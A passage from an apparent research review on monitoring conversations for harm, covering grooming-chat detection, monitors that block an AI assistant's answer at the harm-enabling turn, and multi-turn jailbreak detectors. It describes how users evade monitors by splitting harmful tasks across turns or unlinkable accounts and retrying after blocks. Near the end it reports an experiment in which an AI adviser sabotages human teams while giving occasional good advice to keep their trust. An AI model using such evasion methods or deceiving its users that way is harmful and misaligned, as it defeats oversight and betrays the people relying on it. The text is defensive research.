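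Some of the 54 badly timed alerts may therefore have been slightly late rather than premature. But the 15 well-timed alerts could be due to chance. If 20 of the first 90 messages in a typical chat are grooming messages, an alert placed at random among those 90 would land on one 22% of the time, which matches the observed rate of 15 out of 69. A better test would count an alert as premature only if no risky turn had come before it.

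The labels can also be too broad. A single sexual remark is enough for a turn to be labelled risky, but it doesn't distinguish grooming from flirting between adults. An and colleagues show a sexual chat between consenting adults in which the older monitor raised an alert and theirs did not, but one example cannot show how often that happens. They had only 77 labelled grooming chats for training, which they say is too few to cover the range of offenders' methods.

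### Normal chats that end too soon

A more serious problem in both studies is that the grooming chats are much longer than the normal ones. In the test set of An and colleagues, grooming chats average 2,050 turns and normal ones 36. No normal segment in PANC has more than 150 messages, whereas 93 of the 94 grooming chats in the study by Tudini and colleagues do. A program that ignored the text and alerted whenever a chat reached message 151 would therefore catch almost all the offenders and raise no false alarms, for an F1 of about 0.99. That is higher than the F1 of every monitor in these experiments, although the program would lose most of its latency-weighted F1 because it acts so late.

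The real monitors use the text of the chats, and there is no evidence that they only measure length. But short normal chats help any monitor that waits before flagging, because most of these chats end before the monitor has had much chance to flag them by mistake. An and colleagues trained their monitor on normal chats that averaged 121 turns, so it may have learned to wait longer than most of the test chats last.

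The false alarm rate per chat is therefore misleading. The normal test chats contain about 422,000 messages, so the older monitor's 252 false alarms amount to one per 1,700 messages, and the new one's 56 to one per 7,500. If those rates held in longer chats, the older monitor would flag about 70% of innocent chats that ran to 2,000 messages, and the new one about 23%. These percentages are too high if the false alarms cluster in a few sexual chats. Only a test on long innocent chats could establish the actual rates, and Vogt and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how well their results on segments carry over to complete chats.

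The normal chats are also unrepresentative, because few of the people in PAN's public channels and Omegle chats know each other well. Vogt and colleagues show two excerpts from grooming chats that BERT-large flagged, and say they could just as well come from a couple. Affectionate talk is a sign of grooming in their data because hardly any normal chat contains it, but on a real messaging service it would often cause false alarms.

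Better data on ordinary chats may come from children's platforms. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) covers 38,856 conversations from a gaming platform popular with children. A language model labeled 5,208 of them (13%) "absolutely unsafe", a category that covers more than grooming. But the researchers split the messages into blocks of 50 lines, so it is again impossible to tell how far a chat had progressed.

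### Newer language models on old chats

Language models larger than BERT (2018) have since improved the results on PAN's data. Hamm and McKeever (2025), in *Comparing machine learning models with a focus on tone*, trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, to identify the offenders and reached an F1 of 0.99, compared with 0.87 for the 2012 winner. But the model read whole conversations, so the result doesn't show how early it could have raised an alert.

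Such a high score on these data also needs careful interpretation. PAN's organisers labelled the chats by source, not by content, and Hamm and McKeever point out that some of the supposedly normal Omegle chats may contain grooming. If a monitor correctly flagged those chats, the scoring would count them as false positives. *Large-scale analysis of grooming in modern social networks* (2020) adds that PAN's organisers did not remove cues specific to each platform, so a classifier may score well by recognising the website. If so, a better language model would also recognise the website more accurately.

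General-purpose models not trained for the task did badly at first. In *Helpful or Harmful?* (2024), Llama 2 classified one grooming chat as harmless because the participants were "making each other feel good". Current models are far more capable, so this failure is mostly of historical interest, but the same lack of test data would make them hard to evaluate. The PANC chats are from 2012 or earlier and contain no emojis, and young people's language has changed a lot since then.

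### Decoys and real victims

All the grooming chats in PANC are with adults posing as children and hoping for a conviction. Ringenberg and colleagues compared 20 such chats with 20 involving real victims and 20 involving police officers posing as children. Each percentage is the share of chats in which a subject came up.

| | Volunteer decoys | Real victims | Police decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in lines | 1,425 | 523 | 257 |
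| Age difference | 95% | 35% | 90% |
| Sexual history | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| What the child would be willing to do | 85% | 55% | 25% |
| Phone calls | 75% | 55% | 25% |

The lengths are approximate because many police transcripts are incomplete. The content differs because decoys need evidence for a court, so they state their age early and ask about hints to get the offender to spell them out. Real victims rarely did this. They often knew the offender already, so neither side needed to mention the age gap. Victims also ended uncomfortable exchanges sooner and more firmly than decoys did.

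Relying on decoy chats could make early detection look easier than it is. Volunteer decoys and the offenders they met usually exchanged ages near the start of the chat, which may be one of the cues behind alerts at message 18. In a chat with a real victim, that cue would often be missing, and the offender might never have to state a sexual aim explicitly. Vogt and colleagues note that the decoy chats also lack the threats and extortion that occur in some real cases. A monitor trained on decoy chats therefore has no examples of either to learn from.

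Two studies have trained language models on real victims' chats, with mixed results. In *Evaluating Language Models on Grooming Risk Estimation Using Fuzzy Theory*, Bihani, Ringenberg and Rayz (2025) had a model estimate how many of twelve grooming tactics appear in three consecutive messages. For the most dangerous passages, its mean squared error was 9.1 on victims' chats, 7.8 on volunteer decoys' chats and 6.6 on police chats. An error of 9.1 means the estimate was typically off by about three tactics. The model did worst where offenders used indirect language without sexual words.

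A follow-up, *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification* (Bihani and Rayz, 2025), tested how well models sort passages of four messages into three levels of risk. This time the best F1 was higher for victims' chats (0.68) than for volunteer decoys' chats (0.60), so real victims' chats are not always harder to classify. Misspellings and coded words may explain part of the difference, since 31% of the words in decoy chats were outside the model's vocabulary, compared with 21% in victims' chats.

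Neither study included normal chats, so neither measured false alarms, and both trained and tested each model on the same kind of chat. An operator would more likely have to train a monitor on decoy chats and use it to protect children, because real victims' chats are hard to obtain. Even police decoy chats can be unavailable. Tudini and colleagues asked four Australian police forces and the South Australian courts for chats and received none. The 20 victims' chats that Ringenberg and colleagues obtained from US agencies are too few to train a monitor, but enough for a first check of whether a monitor trained on decoy chats still raises an alert, and at which message.

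## Experiments on finding the turn at which an assistant's answer enables harm

Waiting is less risky for a monitor that can hold back an AI assistant's answer than for one that watches a grooming chat. Shen and colleagues built TurnGate, a small language model, to use this advantage by blocking the answer at the turn where it would enable harm, and no earlier.

### Defining the right turn

Shen and colleagues describe the monitor's input at each turn as

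x = (h, q, r),

where h is the conversation so far, q is the new question and r is the drafted answer. For a harmful goal g, the function Suff(x, g) equals 1 if all this information together is enough to achieve the goal, and 0 otherwise. The harm-enabling turn, t*, is the first turn at which Suff(x, g) = 1. A benign conversation has no such turn, so its t* is infinite. The monitor never sees g, which serves only to label the data.

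On the *TurnGate* (2026) project website, Shen, Wei and colleagues assign a value to each of five outcomes. They call the average value over all conversations J, and the best monitor has the highest J.

| Conversation | What the monitor does | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Passes every answer | + u_ben |
| Benign | Blocks an answer (false alarm) | − c_fp |
| Harmful | Blocks at t* | + u_hit |
| Harmful | Passes the answer at t* (miss) | − c_miss |
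| Harmful | Blocks before t* | − c_early × (1 − φ) |

Because the penalties are separate, an operator can make the penalty for a miss ten times that for a false alarm, or the reverse. The last row is a penalty for blocking a harmful user too soon, which ERDE and latency-weighted F1 don't include. It shrinks as φ, the credit for an early block, rises from 0 to 1.

Shen and colleagues score early blocks in three ways. For a block at turn b, the strict score is zero unless b = t*, the linear score is b ÷ t*, and the squared score is (b ÷ t*)². The table shows these scores for the invented conversation about tracking a young woman, where t* is turn 8.

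| Block at turn | Strict | Linear | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The linear score still gives a monitor a quarter of the credit for blocking the stalker at turn 2, after two ordinary questions about location sharing. The score depends only on the distance in turns, not on what those turns contain.

### Sixteen thousand simulated conversations

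To train and test TurnGate, Shen and colleagues generated a dataset called MTID. They started with 400 harmful and 400 benign prompts from an existing collection, half about chemistry and half about cybersecurity. For each prompt, a program played the user in 20 conversations with GPT-5.2, planning its questions based on the answers and trying another approach when one failed. This produced 8,000 harmful and 8,000 benign dialogues. The benign dialogues cover similar subjects to the harmful ones and serve as hard negatives.

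After each turn, a language model judged whether the dialogue so far was enough to achieve the harmful goal. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rechecked the first turn at which it was enough, called t*, and confirmed that the dialogue was still insufficient one turn earlier. Every harmful dialogue stops at t*, so a miss means that the monitor never blocked the dialogue.

All 20 dialogues from each prompt went into the same data split, so no goal in the test set appeared in the training data. The test set contains about 1,200 harmful and 1,200 benign dialogues, but they come from only 60 prompts of each kind. If dialogues from the same prompt mostly get the same result, the measured false-alarm rate could be off by nearly ten percentage points in either direction.

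### Two stages of training

TurnGate is based on Qwen3-4B, an open model small enough to check every answer without a noticeable delay. In the first stage of training, it learns from single turns labeled with the correct decision, "block" at t* and "pass" everywhere else. Turns with a larger reward or penalty get more weight. This weighting matters because "pass" turns far outnumber "block" turns. When Shen and colleagues gave every turn equal weight, the model missed 74% of harmful dialogues.

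The second stage trains the monitor by reinforcement learning on the recorded dialogues. Each decision receives a value from the table of outcomes, plus part of the value of later decisions. A block at turn 2 therefore counts against the monitor both for being early and for cutting off the useful turns that would have followed. A further term limits how far the monitor can move from what it learned in the first stage.

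### Results on the test dialogues

The table compares TurnGate with other monitors on the same test data. The first three rows use the same underlying model.

| Monitor | Benign dialogues passed | Harmful: blocked early | Harmful: blocked at t* | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 83% | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| First training stage only | 84% | 28% | 34% | 38% |
| Trained on whole-dialogue labels | 61% | 63% | 28% | 9% |
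| GPT-5.2, reads questions and answers | 83% | 7% | 14% | 79% |
| GPT-5.2, reads questions only | 65% | 30% | 29% | 41% |
| Qwen3Guard | 86% | 9% | 12% | 79% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

TurnGate blocked 82% of the harmful dialogues, half of them at exactly the right turn. The published averages imply that its early blocks came about two turns too soon, when the dialogue was a little less than halfway to t*. These dialogues are short, so the early blocks often came around turn 2.

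Reinforcement learning, the second stage, reduced misses from 38% to 18%, but early blocks rose by 13 percentage points and exact blocks by only 7. It mainly made the monitor more likely to block harmful dialogues. The monitor did not block many more benign ones, which suggests that the early turns of these harmful dialogues already differ from those of the benign ones.

Training on labels for whole dialogues worked much worse, as it did for grooming chats. It treats every turn of a harmful dialogue as harmful, including the ordinary questions at the start. The resulting model missed few harmful dialogues but blocked 39% of the benign ones.

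Ordinary guard models, which developers train to recognise unsafe messages, missed most of the harm in the TurnGate experiments. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) helps to explain why. For that benchmark, a program split 253 harmful tasks into parts, and three guard models that judged each part alone labelled about 97% of the parts benign. But the guards in the TurnGate experiments could read the whole conversation, so giving them more text was not enough.

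### Whether reading the answer helps

Shen and colleagues credit part of TurnGate's performance to reading the drafted answer, but they did not train a version without it. In their comparison of prompted monitors, reading the answers even seemed to reduce detection. GPT-5.2 blocked 59% of harmful dialogues when it read only the questions and 21% when it also read the answers, although the question-only monitor blocked twice as many benign dialogues. The two monitors also had different instructions. The question-only monitor was told to judge whether the questions together served a harmful aim, while the monitor that also read the answers was told to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content. The latter instruction was poorly suited to the task, because an answer can complete a harmful plan without looking harmful in itself.

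*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) offers a better comparison. It tests monitors on AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks as well as answering questions. The benchmark includes 583 benign recordings and 582 in which a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. An alert counts as well timed if it falls between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that achieves the overall goal.

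One of their monitors read the user's messages and the tools' output. A variant also saw what the assistant was doing and judged that action. With false alarms limited to 10%, both caught about 94% of the harmful recordings, but the share of well-timed first alerts rose from 14% with the first monitor to 34% with the variant.

Pramod and colleagues provide the closest thing to an independent check of the idea behind TurnGate, although they did not test TurnGate itself. The monitors that judged the agent's actions placed their first alert in the right stretch in only 33% to 50% of harmful recordings, even though that stretch had a median length of ten messages. Nearly all the badly timed alerts were early. Most of the early alerts the researchers inspected fell on preparatory steps, and only 1 in 21 came before any harmful content appeared. The percentages are somewhat inflated because the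 researchers chose each monitor's threshold on the test data. With thresholds chosen on separate data, the share of well-timed alerts fell by an average of about 12 percentage points for one of the models.

They also found that monitors react to a request even when the assistant refuses it. They copied the harmful recordings but had the assistant refuse at the first harmful step, so nothing harmful happened. Most models still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies, though a monitor that judged the answer would let a refusal pass.

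Anthropic found that judging questions and answers together helped with a different problem, users who disguise a dangerous request or its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two systems that paid testers tried to defeat. Separate checks on the question and the answer let through 13 serious attacks in 695,000 queries, while a joint check let through 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. Two successful attacks are too few for a precise estimate, and the joint check also used a larger model to read the answers.

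Checking only the user's requests can still prevent most of the harmful help. *HRGuard* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) studies assistants that help users manipulate a partner or someone they are dating. Its monitor adds each turn's risk to a running total that fades over time. Without the monitor, the eight assistants tested helped in an average of 79% of harmful conversations. The rate fell to 13% when the monitor checked only the user's requests, 10% when it checked only the answers, and zero when it checked both. Each single check failed almost completely with one of the eight assistants. Excluding those two cases, the rates are about 4.5% for requests and 0.2% for answers. However, the monitor ran only on users labelled as manipulators, so these figures don't measure false alarms.

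The answer also helps only if the monitor evaluates it before the user receives it. *THRD* (2026) describes a defence that evaluates each answer after the user has received it and uses the result at the next turn. The stated reason is that one partly helpful answer rarely completes a harmful plan. This holds for most turns, but the answer at the harm-enabling turn does so by definition, so such a monitor acts one turn too late.

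### Unfamiliar subjects

Shen and colleagues trained separate monitors on chemistry and cybersecurity and tested each on both subjects.

| Trained on | Tested on | Benign dialogues blocked | Harmful: blocked at t* | Harmful: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity | 7% | 40% | 21% |
| Chemistry | Cybersecurity | 14% | 27% | 50% |
| Chemistry | Chemistry | 3% | 42% | 12% |
| Cybersecurity | Chemistry | 26% | 33% | 41% |

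They call the loss on unfamiliar subjects moderate, and TurnGate still scored better overall than the alternatives they tried, but the loss would be serious for an operator. Misses more than doubled in one direction and more than tripled in the other, and the monitor trained on cybersecurity blocked ten times as many benign chemistry dialogues as the one trained on chemistry. A monitor that had learned to recognise harmful plans in general should depend less on the subject.

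The two specialised monitors also had far lower false alarm rates on their own subjects (3% and 7%) than the monitor trained on both (17%). Operators may therefore do better with a separate monitor for each kind of danger, provided they can tell which one to use for a given conversation.

### Users who try again

In the tests described so far, the user's questions were fixed in advance. Shen and colleagues also tested TurnGate against a simulated user that could return to an earlier point in the conversation after a block and try a different route. This user reached 26% of its harmful goals in the first round, which allowed five attempts, and just under 68% after five rounds. Against a monitor that inferred the user's intent from the conversation, it reached about 77% after five rounds.

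A monitor that judges every attempt separately gives a persistent user many chances. The operator could make repeated attempts harder by counting blocks and restricting an account after several. But this would also make false alarms more harmful, since a chemistry student might be blocked several times in one evening and have their account restricted.

Users can also spread their questions over several accounts, so that no single conversation reveals which turn enables harm. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, point out that a monitor which scores one conversation at a time cannot detect this misuse. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, argue that TurnGate and similar systems depend for their good results on access to the whole history from which a user combines answers.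 They prove that when the service cannot link the accounts and the user can keep retrying, no monitor that relies on the requests and known account links can keep both false alarms and successful misuse low. In their experiments, a simulated user that learned from each block succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that followed a fixed plan.

### Precision in ordinary traffic

At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 and its test rates, TurnGate would block 82 of the 100 harmful conversations in every 100,000, along with 16.6% of the benign ones, about 16,580. Its precision would be

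82 ÷ (82 + 16,580) = 0.5%,

or about 200 benign users blocked for every harmful one. Counting only blocks at the exact turn as correct would halve the precision again.

This estimate is too pessimistic for a real service because it assumes that every benign user talks about subjects like those in the hard negatives, when most talk about other things. Suppose 1 benign conversation in 100 resembles a hard negative and TurnGate never blocks the rest. It would then raise about 166 false alarms, and its precision would be 82 ÷ 248, or 33%. The true precision depends on how often TurnGate blocks ordinary conversations, which cannot be measured from the hard negatives.

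Results from other systems indicate how much the choice of benign data matters. The final system of Cunningham and colleagues flagged only 0.05% of Anthropic's real traffic, though it covers a narrower set of dangers. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a monitor on a stream that mixed harmful requests with many unrelated ones. The monitor receives only the requests, with no information about who sent them, and it detected more than 76% of harmful aims with a false-alarm rate below 0.2%. If that false-alarm rate applied to whole conversations, precision at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would be about 28%. But the false-alarm rate per conversation would be higher, because each conversation contains several requests.

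Hard negatives are still the right test for fairness, because TurnGate's 17% is closer to what chemists, security researchers and people who write about crime would experience.

### Who decides what is sufficient

All these timing results depend on the labels for t*, which language models supplied. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the correct turn can vary with the judge and with what the user already knows. For example, a stalker who knows the woman's street needs less from the assistant than one who knows only her name.

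Other studies show that such judges can disagree widely. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two recent judge models differed by about 30% in how often they rated attacks on the same assistant as successful. *HarmMetric Eval* (2025) found that prompted judges overrate empty replies, such as an answer that promises step-by-step instructions but gives none. This error would put t* too early, and a monitor trained on such labels would learn to block prematurely and be scored as correct. When Pramod and colleagues had two models label the first harmful step in 40 recordings, the models chose the same message in 67.5% of them. Even a perfect monitor could therefore score well below 100% for exact timing, depending on which labels it was scored against.

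*SafeTy Reasoning Elicitation Alignment for Multi-Turn Dialogues* (2025) instead used human labels. People graded the turns of 2,177 dialogues, giving a severity from 0 to 10 where they saw harmful intent. An operator could use these grades to set a different threshold for each kind of danger, which yes-or-no labels don't allow. But the raters knew the attacker's goal from the start, which may have made innocent early questions look suspicious.

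A deeper problem is that Shen and colleagues set t* to infinity whenever the starting prompt was benign, without asking whether the answers would help someone else do harm. One of their examples is an academic conversation about drug trafficking whose last question concerns gaps in border enforcement. GPT-5.2 blocked the answer to that question, and the scoring counts this as a false alarm even though a trafficker might have found the answer useful.

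In the invented conversation, the worried parent and the stalker could ask the same eight questions and receive the same method for finding the woman. The dataset's rules would mark a harm-enabling turn only in the stalker's conversation. No monitor can match both labels, because it receives identical input in both cases. An operator who cares about what the answer makes possible should block it for both users. Blocking the parent is then a consequence the operator knowingly accepts, not an error.

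### Simulated and real users

The harmful and benign users in MTID are all programs, and Shen and colleagues warn that TurnGate may have learned patterns in the simulated attacks. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 simulators with real users on coding and writing tasks and found large differences. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers in customer service conversations were more cooperative than real ones and gave more specific details. *SimulatorArena* (2025), however, concludes that simulators that follow detailed user profiles can be an effective, cheap substitute for people.

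None of these studies included people with harmful aims, so they can only suggest where TurnGate might go wrong. A simulated user pursues its goal in every turn, which may be why the monitor so often distinguished harmful dialogues from benign ones by turn 2. A real user might change the subject, ask vaguely or return a week later. Pramod and colleagues mixed benign requests into their harmful recordings to imitate some of this, but a language model wrote those conversations too. A stronger test would be to run TurnGate on real conversations labelled by human experts, including long ones in which the user's aim changes.

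### Self-harm

Identifying the harm-enabling turn is useful when a person lacks the knowledge needed to cause harm. It applies to self-harm only when the person asks for a method, because withholding the answer may then prevent harm. Many people at risk never ask for a method or already have the means. Their conversations can become increasingly alarming without the assistant ever giving an answer that enables harm, so a monitor that waited for such an answer would never alert.

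Blocking is also the wrong response for most of them. Tan and colleagues similarly distinguish people who want to manipulate others from people who suspect that someone is manipulating them. Their monitor refuses to help the manipulators, while the possible victims should get help recognising the danger, setting boundaries and finding support. Shen and colleagues likewise suggest replacing the choice between passing and blocking with safe, supportive answers.

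For self-harm, a monitor would look for the first turn at which the person's messages justify an offer of help. That turn depends on evidence about the person, as in the eRisk tasks, and the assistant's answer matters mainly for its effect on them. The penalties would also change, because TurnGate's objective penalizes an early block, while an early offer of help does little harm.

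## Experiments on how much the opening turns reveal

TurnGate often blocked harmful dialogues around turn 2, which suggests that simulated attackers reveal some of their intent at the start. Other experiments test more directly whether a monitor can predict that a conversation will become harmful before any single message is harmful. Most use jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk an AI assistant into breaking its rules, here over several turns.

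### The path of a conversation

*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) looks for warning signs in the path a conversation takes. It represents each message as a point in a space where messages with similar wording or meaning lie close together, and the sequence of points forms the path. It then measures the path's length, the distance between its ends, how direct it is and when it jumps suddenly.

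The data are 7,525 attacks by a program that had up to eight turns to draw a harmful answer out of one of four AI assistants by escalating in small steps. About 70% succeeded. The classifier has to distinguish the successful attacks from the failed ones. The data include no benign conversations, so the experiment cannot show whether the path separates attackers from ordinary users.

The classifier initially ranked successful attacks above failed ones with an AUC of 0.991 (guessing gives 0.5), almost entirely because they differed in length. Failed attacks always used all eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average. Ozmen and Majumdar therefore kept only the attacks that lasted at least six turns, cut them to six, and then removed turns one by one from the end. For comparison, they gave the same prefixes to the guard model Llama Guard 4.

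| Turns seen | AUC, path | Precision, path | Recall, path | AUC, Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.49 |

After two turns, the path still predicts the outcome better than chance, while Llama Guard 4 does not. But 22% of these attacks succeeded, so flagging all of them would give a precision of 0.22. Based on the published figures, the path-based classifier flagged 59% of the attacks that went on to succeed and about 38% of those that failed. A flag is about 1.6 times as likely for a successful attack as for a failed one, which amounts to 0.46 nats of evidence, about a tenth of what Wald's test needed in the earlier example. Nobody has tested whether the classifier treats benign users as it treats failed attackers. If it did,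 a flag at a base rate of 1 in 1,000 would raise the chance of harm to only 0.16%. That might justify switching on a monitor that uses more compute, but it would hardly justify blocking the conversation.

Even this weak signal may have little to do with intent. Attack success rates ranged from 48% to 81% across the four assistants, and the measurements include the assistant's own messages, so a classifier could gain accuracy by recognising which assistant was talking. Of the 5,240 successful attacks, the test also includes only the roughly 640 that lasted six turns or more. It leaves out the shorter ones, which give a monitor the least time to act.

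### Monitors with a memory

DeepContext, the monitor that Albrethsen and colleagues built, reads the user's words but does not reread the whole conversation at every turn. A language model condenses the newest message into a list of numbers, and a small network uses it to update a running state of 2,048 numbers. For each of these numbers, the rule is

new state = (1 − z) × old state + z × proposed value,

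where z lies between 0 and 1 and the network computes it afresh at each turn. A z near 0 keeps the memory of earlier turns, and a z near 1 overwrites it. The final classifier reads both the state and the newest message, so a blatant request can trigger an alert without any history.

On 210 jailbreaks and 800 benign conversations, DeepContext had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%, for an F1 of 0.84. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.51 when given the last five turns and 0.42 when given the full conversation, so more text can make a monitor worse if the harmless part obscures the rest.

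DeepContext's precision implies about 28 false alarms, or 3.5% of the benign conversations. If 1 in 1,000 conversations were harmful, only about 2% of its alerts would be correct. DeepContext took 4.24 turns on average to raise an alert, in conversations with a median of seven turns, but Albrethsen and colleagues did not mark where the harmful request appeared, so the average alone cannot show how many alerts came before it.

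*HoneyRoute* (2026) reports results for another detector, which follows the trend in a conversation's risk score. In one test, the detector caught all 14 gradually escalating attacks, after 3.5 turns on average, and flagged 3.3% of benign conversations. It alerted before the final harmful request in six of the attacks. In the other eight, it alerted only on that request, so it did not have to predict the harmful intent.

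*SafeDream* feeds risk scores into CUSUM and measures how many turns before the compliance point it alerts. The compliance point is the first turn at which at least two of three classifiers judge the assistant's answer harmful. Across three collections of jailbreaks, *SafeDream* alerted an average of 1.06 to 1.20 turns before that point, with false-alarm rates of 6.6% to 8.0%. The five guard models it was compared with judge each turn separately, and on average they alerted after the compliance point. One turn of warning is useful because the assistant can still refuse, but it is little evidence of how much the opening turns reveal. Premature alerts also improve the score, as they do with ERDE and latency-weighted F1.

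### Where the telling turns fall

In the grooming and TurnGate experiments, monitors that learned from whole-dialogue labels came to suspect ordinary openings. *Multiple-instance learning* is one remedy. The system gives each turn a risk score and a weight, and predicts the outcome of the dialogue from

weight₁ × risk₁ + weight₂ × risk₂ + … ,

where the weights add up to 1. Training on many labelled dialogues shifts the weight to the turns that best predict the outcome.

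*ParetoMIL* combines this method with a trigger that learns when to alert. A single setting lets the operator choose earlier or more accurate alerts without retraining. As a conversation continues, its risk score can only stay level or rise, so a long innocent stretch can't cancel an early warning. But a user who has been misunderstood can't lower the score by clarifying later. In the invented conversation, the question about noticing a stranger's tag weakened the evidence against the user, but a score of this kind could not have fallen in response.

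Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, tested a similar design on five collections of dialogues and AI agents' work. They predicted failure at a task, such as an unresolved customer support complaint, rather than harm. They first had three language models rate how relevant each turn of a failed dialogue was to the failure. The models rated only 5% to 11% of turns as highly relevant. The first such turn came, on average, 59% of the way through chats where one person tried to persuade another to donate to charity, and 84% of the way through appointment bookings.

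Learning which turns matter raised the best accuracy on customer support chats from 70% to 81%, compared with training every prefix on the final outcome. On persuasion chats it rose only from 65% to 68%, well within the margin of error. The simpler predictor's score rose earlier but was less accurate, and the more reliable evidence from individual turns came later. Signs of trouble may appear sooner when a stalker has a plan from the start than when a booking goes wrong by accident, but these results are a reason not to assume that the opening turns reveal the outcome.

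In some conversations, no monitor can predict the harmful turn from the text before it. For example, the test data of *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) include benign conversations into which the researchers inserted one malicious turn, and others that the user steers towards harm only in the last message.

### Reading the assistant's activations

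An AI assistant computes internal activations, long lists of numbers, for every token it writes. These may carry information about what it is going to write next. *AERIC* (2026) uses them to anticipate harmful text within a single answer, so its prefix consists of tokens instead of turns. It computes three signals:

- hazard, whether harmful text is likely to begin within the next 16 tokens
- support, whether the answer looks like safe help or an attempt to calm the situation
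- drift, whether the answer is moving away from safe answers to the same prompt

The score is hazard − α × support + β × drift, where α and β set the influence of support and drift. To smooth out jumps, the monitor adds 0.3 times the newest score to 0.7 times the previous smoothed value. Computing the scores slowed the assistant by about 2%, compared with 79% for a separate guard model that reads along.

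AERIC reached an AUC of 0.71 on a collection of subtly harmful dialogue and 0.86 on a collection of harmful advice. Removing the support signal lowered the AUC on harmful advice from 0.84 to 0.69 (both before adding drift), so evidence for an innocent reading mattered a great deal. But these scores come from the end of each answer, so they show that the monitor can recognise harm but not how early it can do so.

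To test timing, the researchers told the assistant Qwen3-8B to answer 320 openly harmful requests without refusing. AERIC alerted within eight tokens on 57.5% of them and within 64 tokens on 64.4%. About nine in ten of those alerts came within the first six words or so of the answer. These early alerts probably reflect the harmful request more than any prediction about the answer. The test included no harmless requests, but the researchers had set the alert threshold on other data so that it flagged at most 10% of safe answers. Lowering that limit to 5% cut the share of harmful answers caught within 16 tokens from 90% to 77%.

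### Experts who sound dangerous

Activations also respond to technical vocabulary. A virologist discussing how to grow a virus for a vaccine uses many of the words that someone planning an attack would use. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) found that detectors reading an assistant's activations raised false alarms on such benign expert talk, even when their training data included many harmless examples from the same fields.

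They blame the way these detectors combine scores. During training, the few highest-scoring tokens dominate, so the detector learns to react to isolated terms. Long conversations make this worse because each technical term is another chance for a false alarm. So an expert who talks for an hour, even without revealing any plan, can look more dangerous than one who asks a single question.

He and colleagues instead average the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, so that one word is no longer enough to trigger an alarm. They also penalise scores that fluctuate in benign examples. At a 1% false-alarm rate, these changes raised recall by about 36% over earlier detectors of the same type. One of their two biology test sets takes its harmless examples from general chats, so the false-alarm rate there is little guide to how often scientists would be wrongly flagged, but the other consists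 of conversations about biology.

Eight overlapping windows can fit into 23 tokens, so the evidence may still come from a single sentence. The remedy should work best for an innocent conversation with a few alarming words, and may help less for a weapons inspector or toxicologist, whose conversations contain such words throughout. The false alarms that Albrethsen and colleagues report have a similar cause. They occurred in complex technical exchanges in which an assistant calls other software, and DeepContext seems to have misclassified complicated instructions as malicious code.

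### Matching topics and lengths

How early a monitor seems to detect harmful intent depends on the benign conversations in the test. In the DeepContext test, the benign conversations were general chats, instructions and software tasks. Their median length was four turns, compared with seven for the jailbreaks. As with the grooming chats, a program that only counted turns would probably have told the two groups apart better than chance.

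SafeDream's tests control for topic by pairing the attacks with benign dialogues on the same subjects. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) controls for length in its later tests. Its first benign set was 183 conversations written by a language model about subjects such as cooking and travel, most of them two turns long. The later tests used 2,000 conversations sampled from realistic traffic, with the same spread of lengths as the attacks. A convincing test of early detection would need to control for both topic and length. Ozmen and Majumdar nearly do this by comparing successful and failed attacks that have the same kinds of goals and the same length. The AUC in that comparison was 0.61 after two turns.

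An even stricter test would use pairs of conversations. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Calling the Bluff*, test whether a detector uses context by giving it dialogues that end in the same line but have different histories. They cite evidence that context changes 38% of people's judgments about whether a message is harmful. To test early detection, the pairs would need to share an opening and then diverge. An alert before they diverged would be wrong for one of the two, and the test would show how soon afterwards the monitor could tell them apart.

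### Ten rounds, five rounds and one

Another experiment, in *Detection of Adversarial Intent in Human-AI Teams Using LLMs* (Musaffar, Singh and Bullo, 2026), measured how much evidence a monitor needs once the harm has begun. It used records of 25 teams, each with three people and an AI adviser, playing 25 rounds of a trivia game. The adviser helped for ten rounds and then began to sabotage the team, sometimes giving good advice to keep the players' trust. Language models read the players' chat, everyone's answers and how much the players trusted each other, and judged whether the adviser was hostile.

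| Rounds seen | Detector | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | o3 | 82% correct |
| 10 | GPT-4.1 | 81% correct |
| 5 | o3 | 82% correct |
| 5 | GPT-4.1 | 79% correct |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini | 50% correct |
| 5 | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | 83% correct |
| 1 | All models without fine-tuning | no hostile rounds caught, no false alarms |
| 1 | GPT-4.1-mini, fine-tuned | all hostile rounds caught, 18% false alarms |

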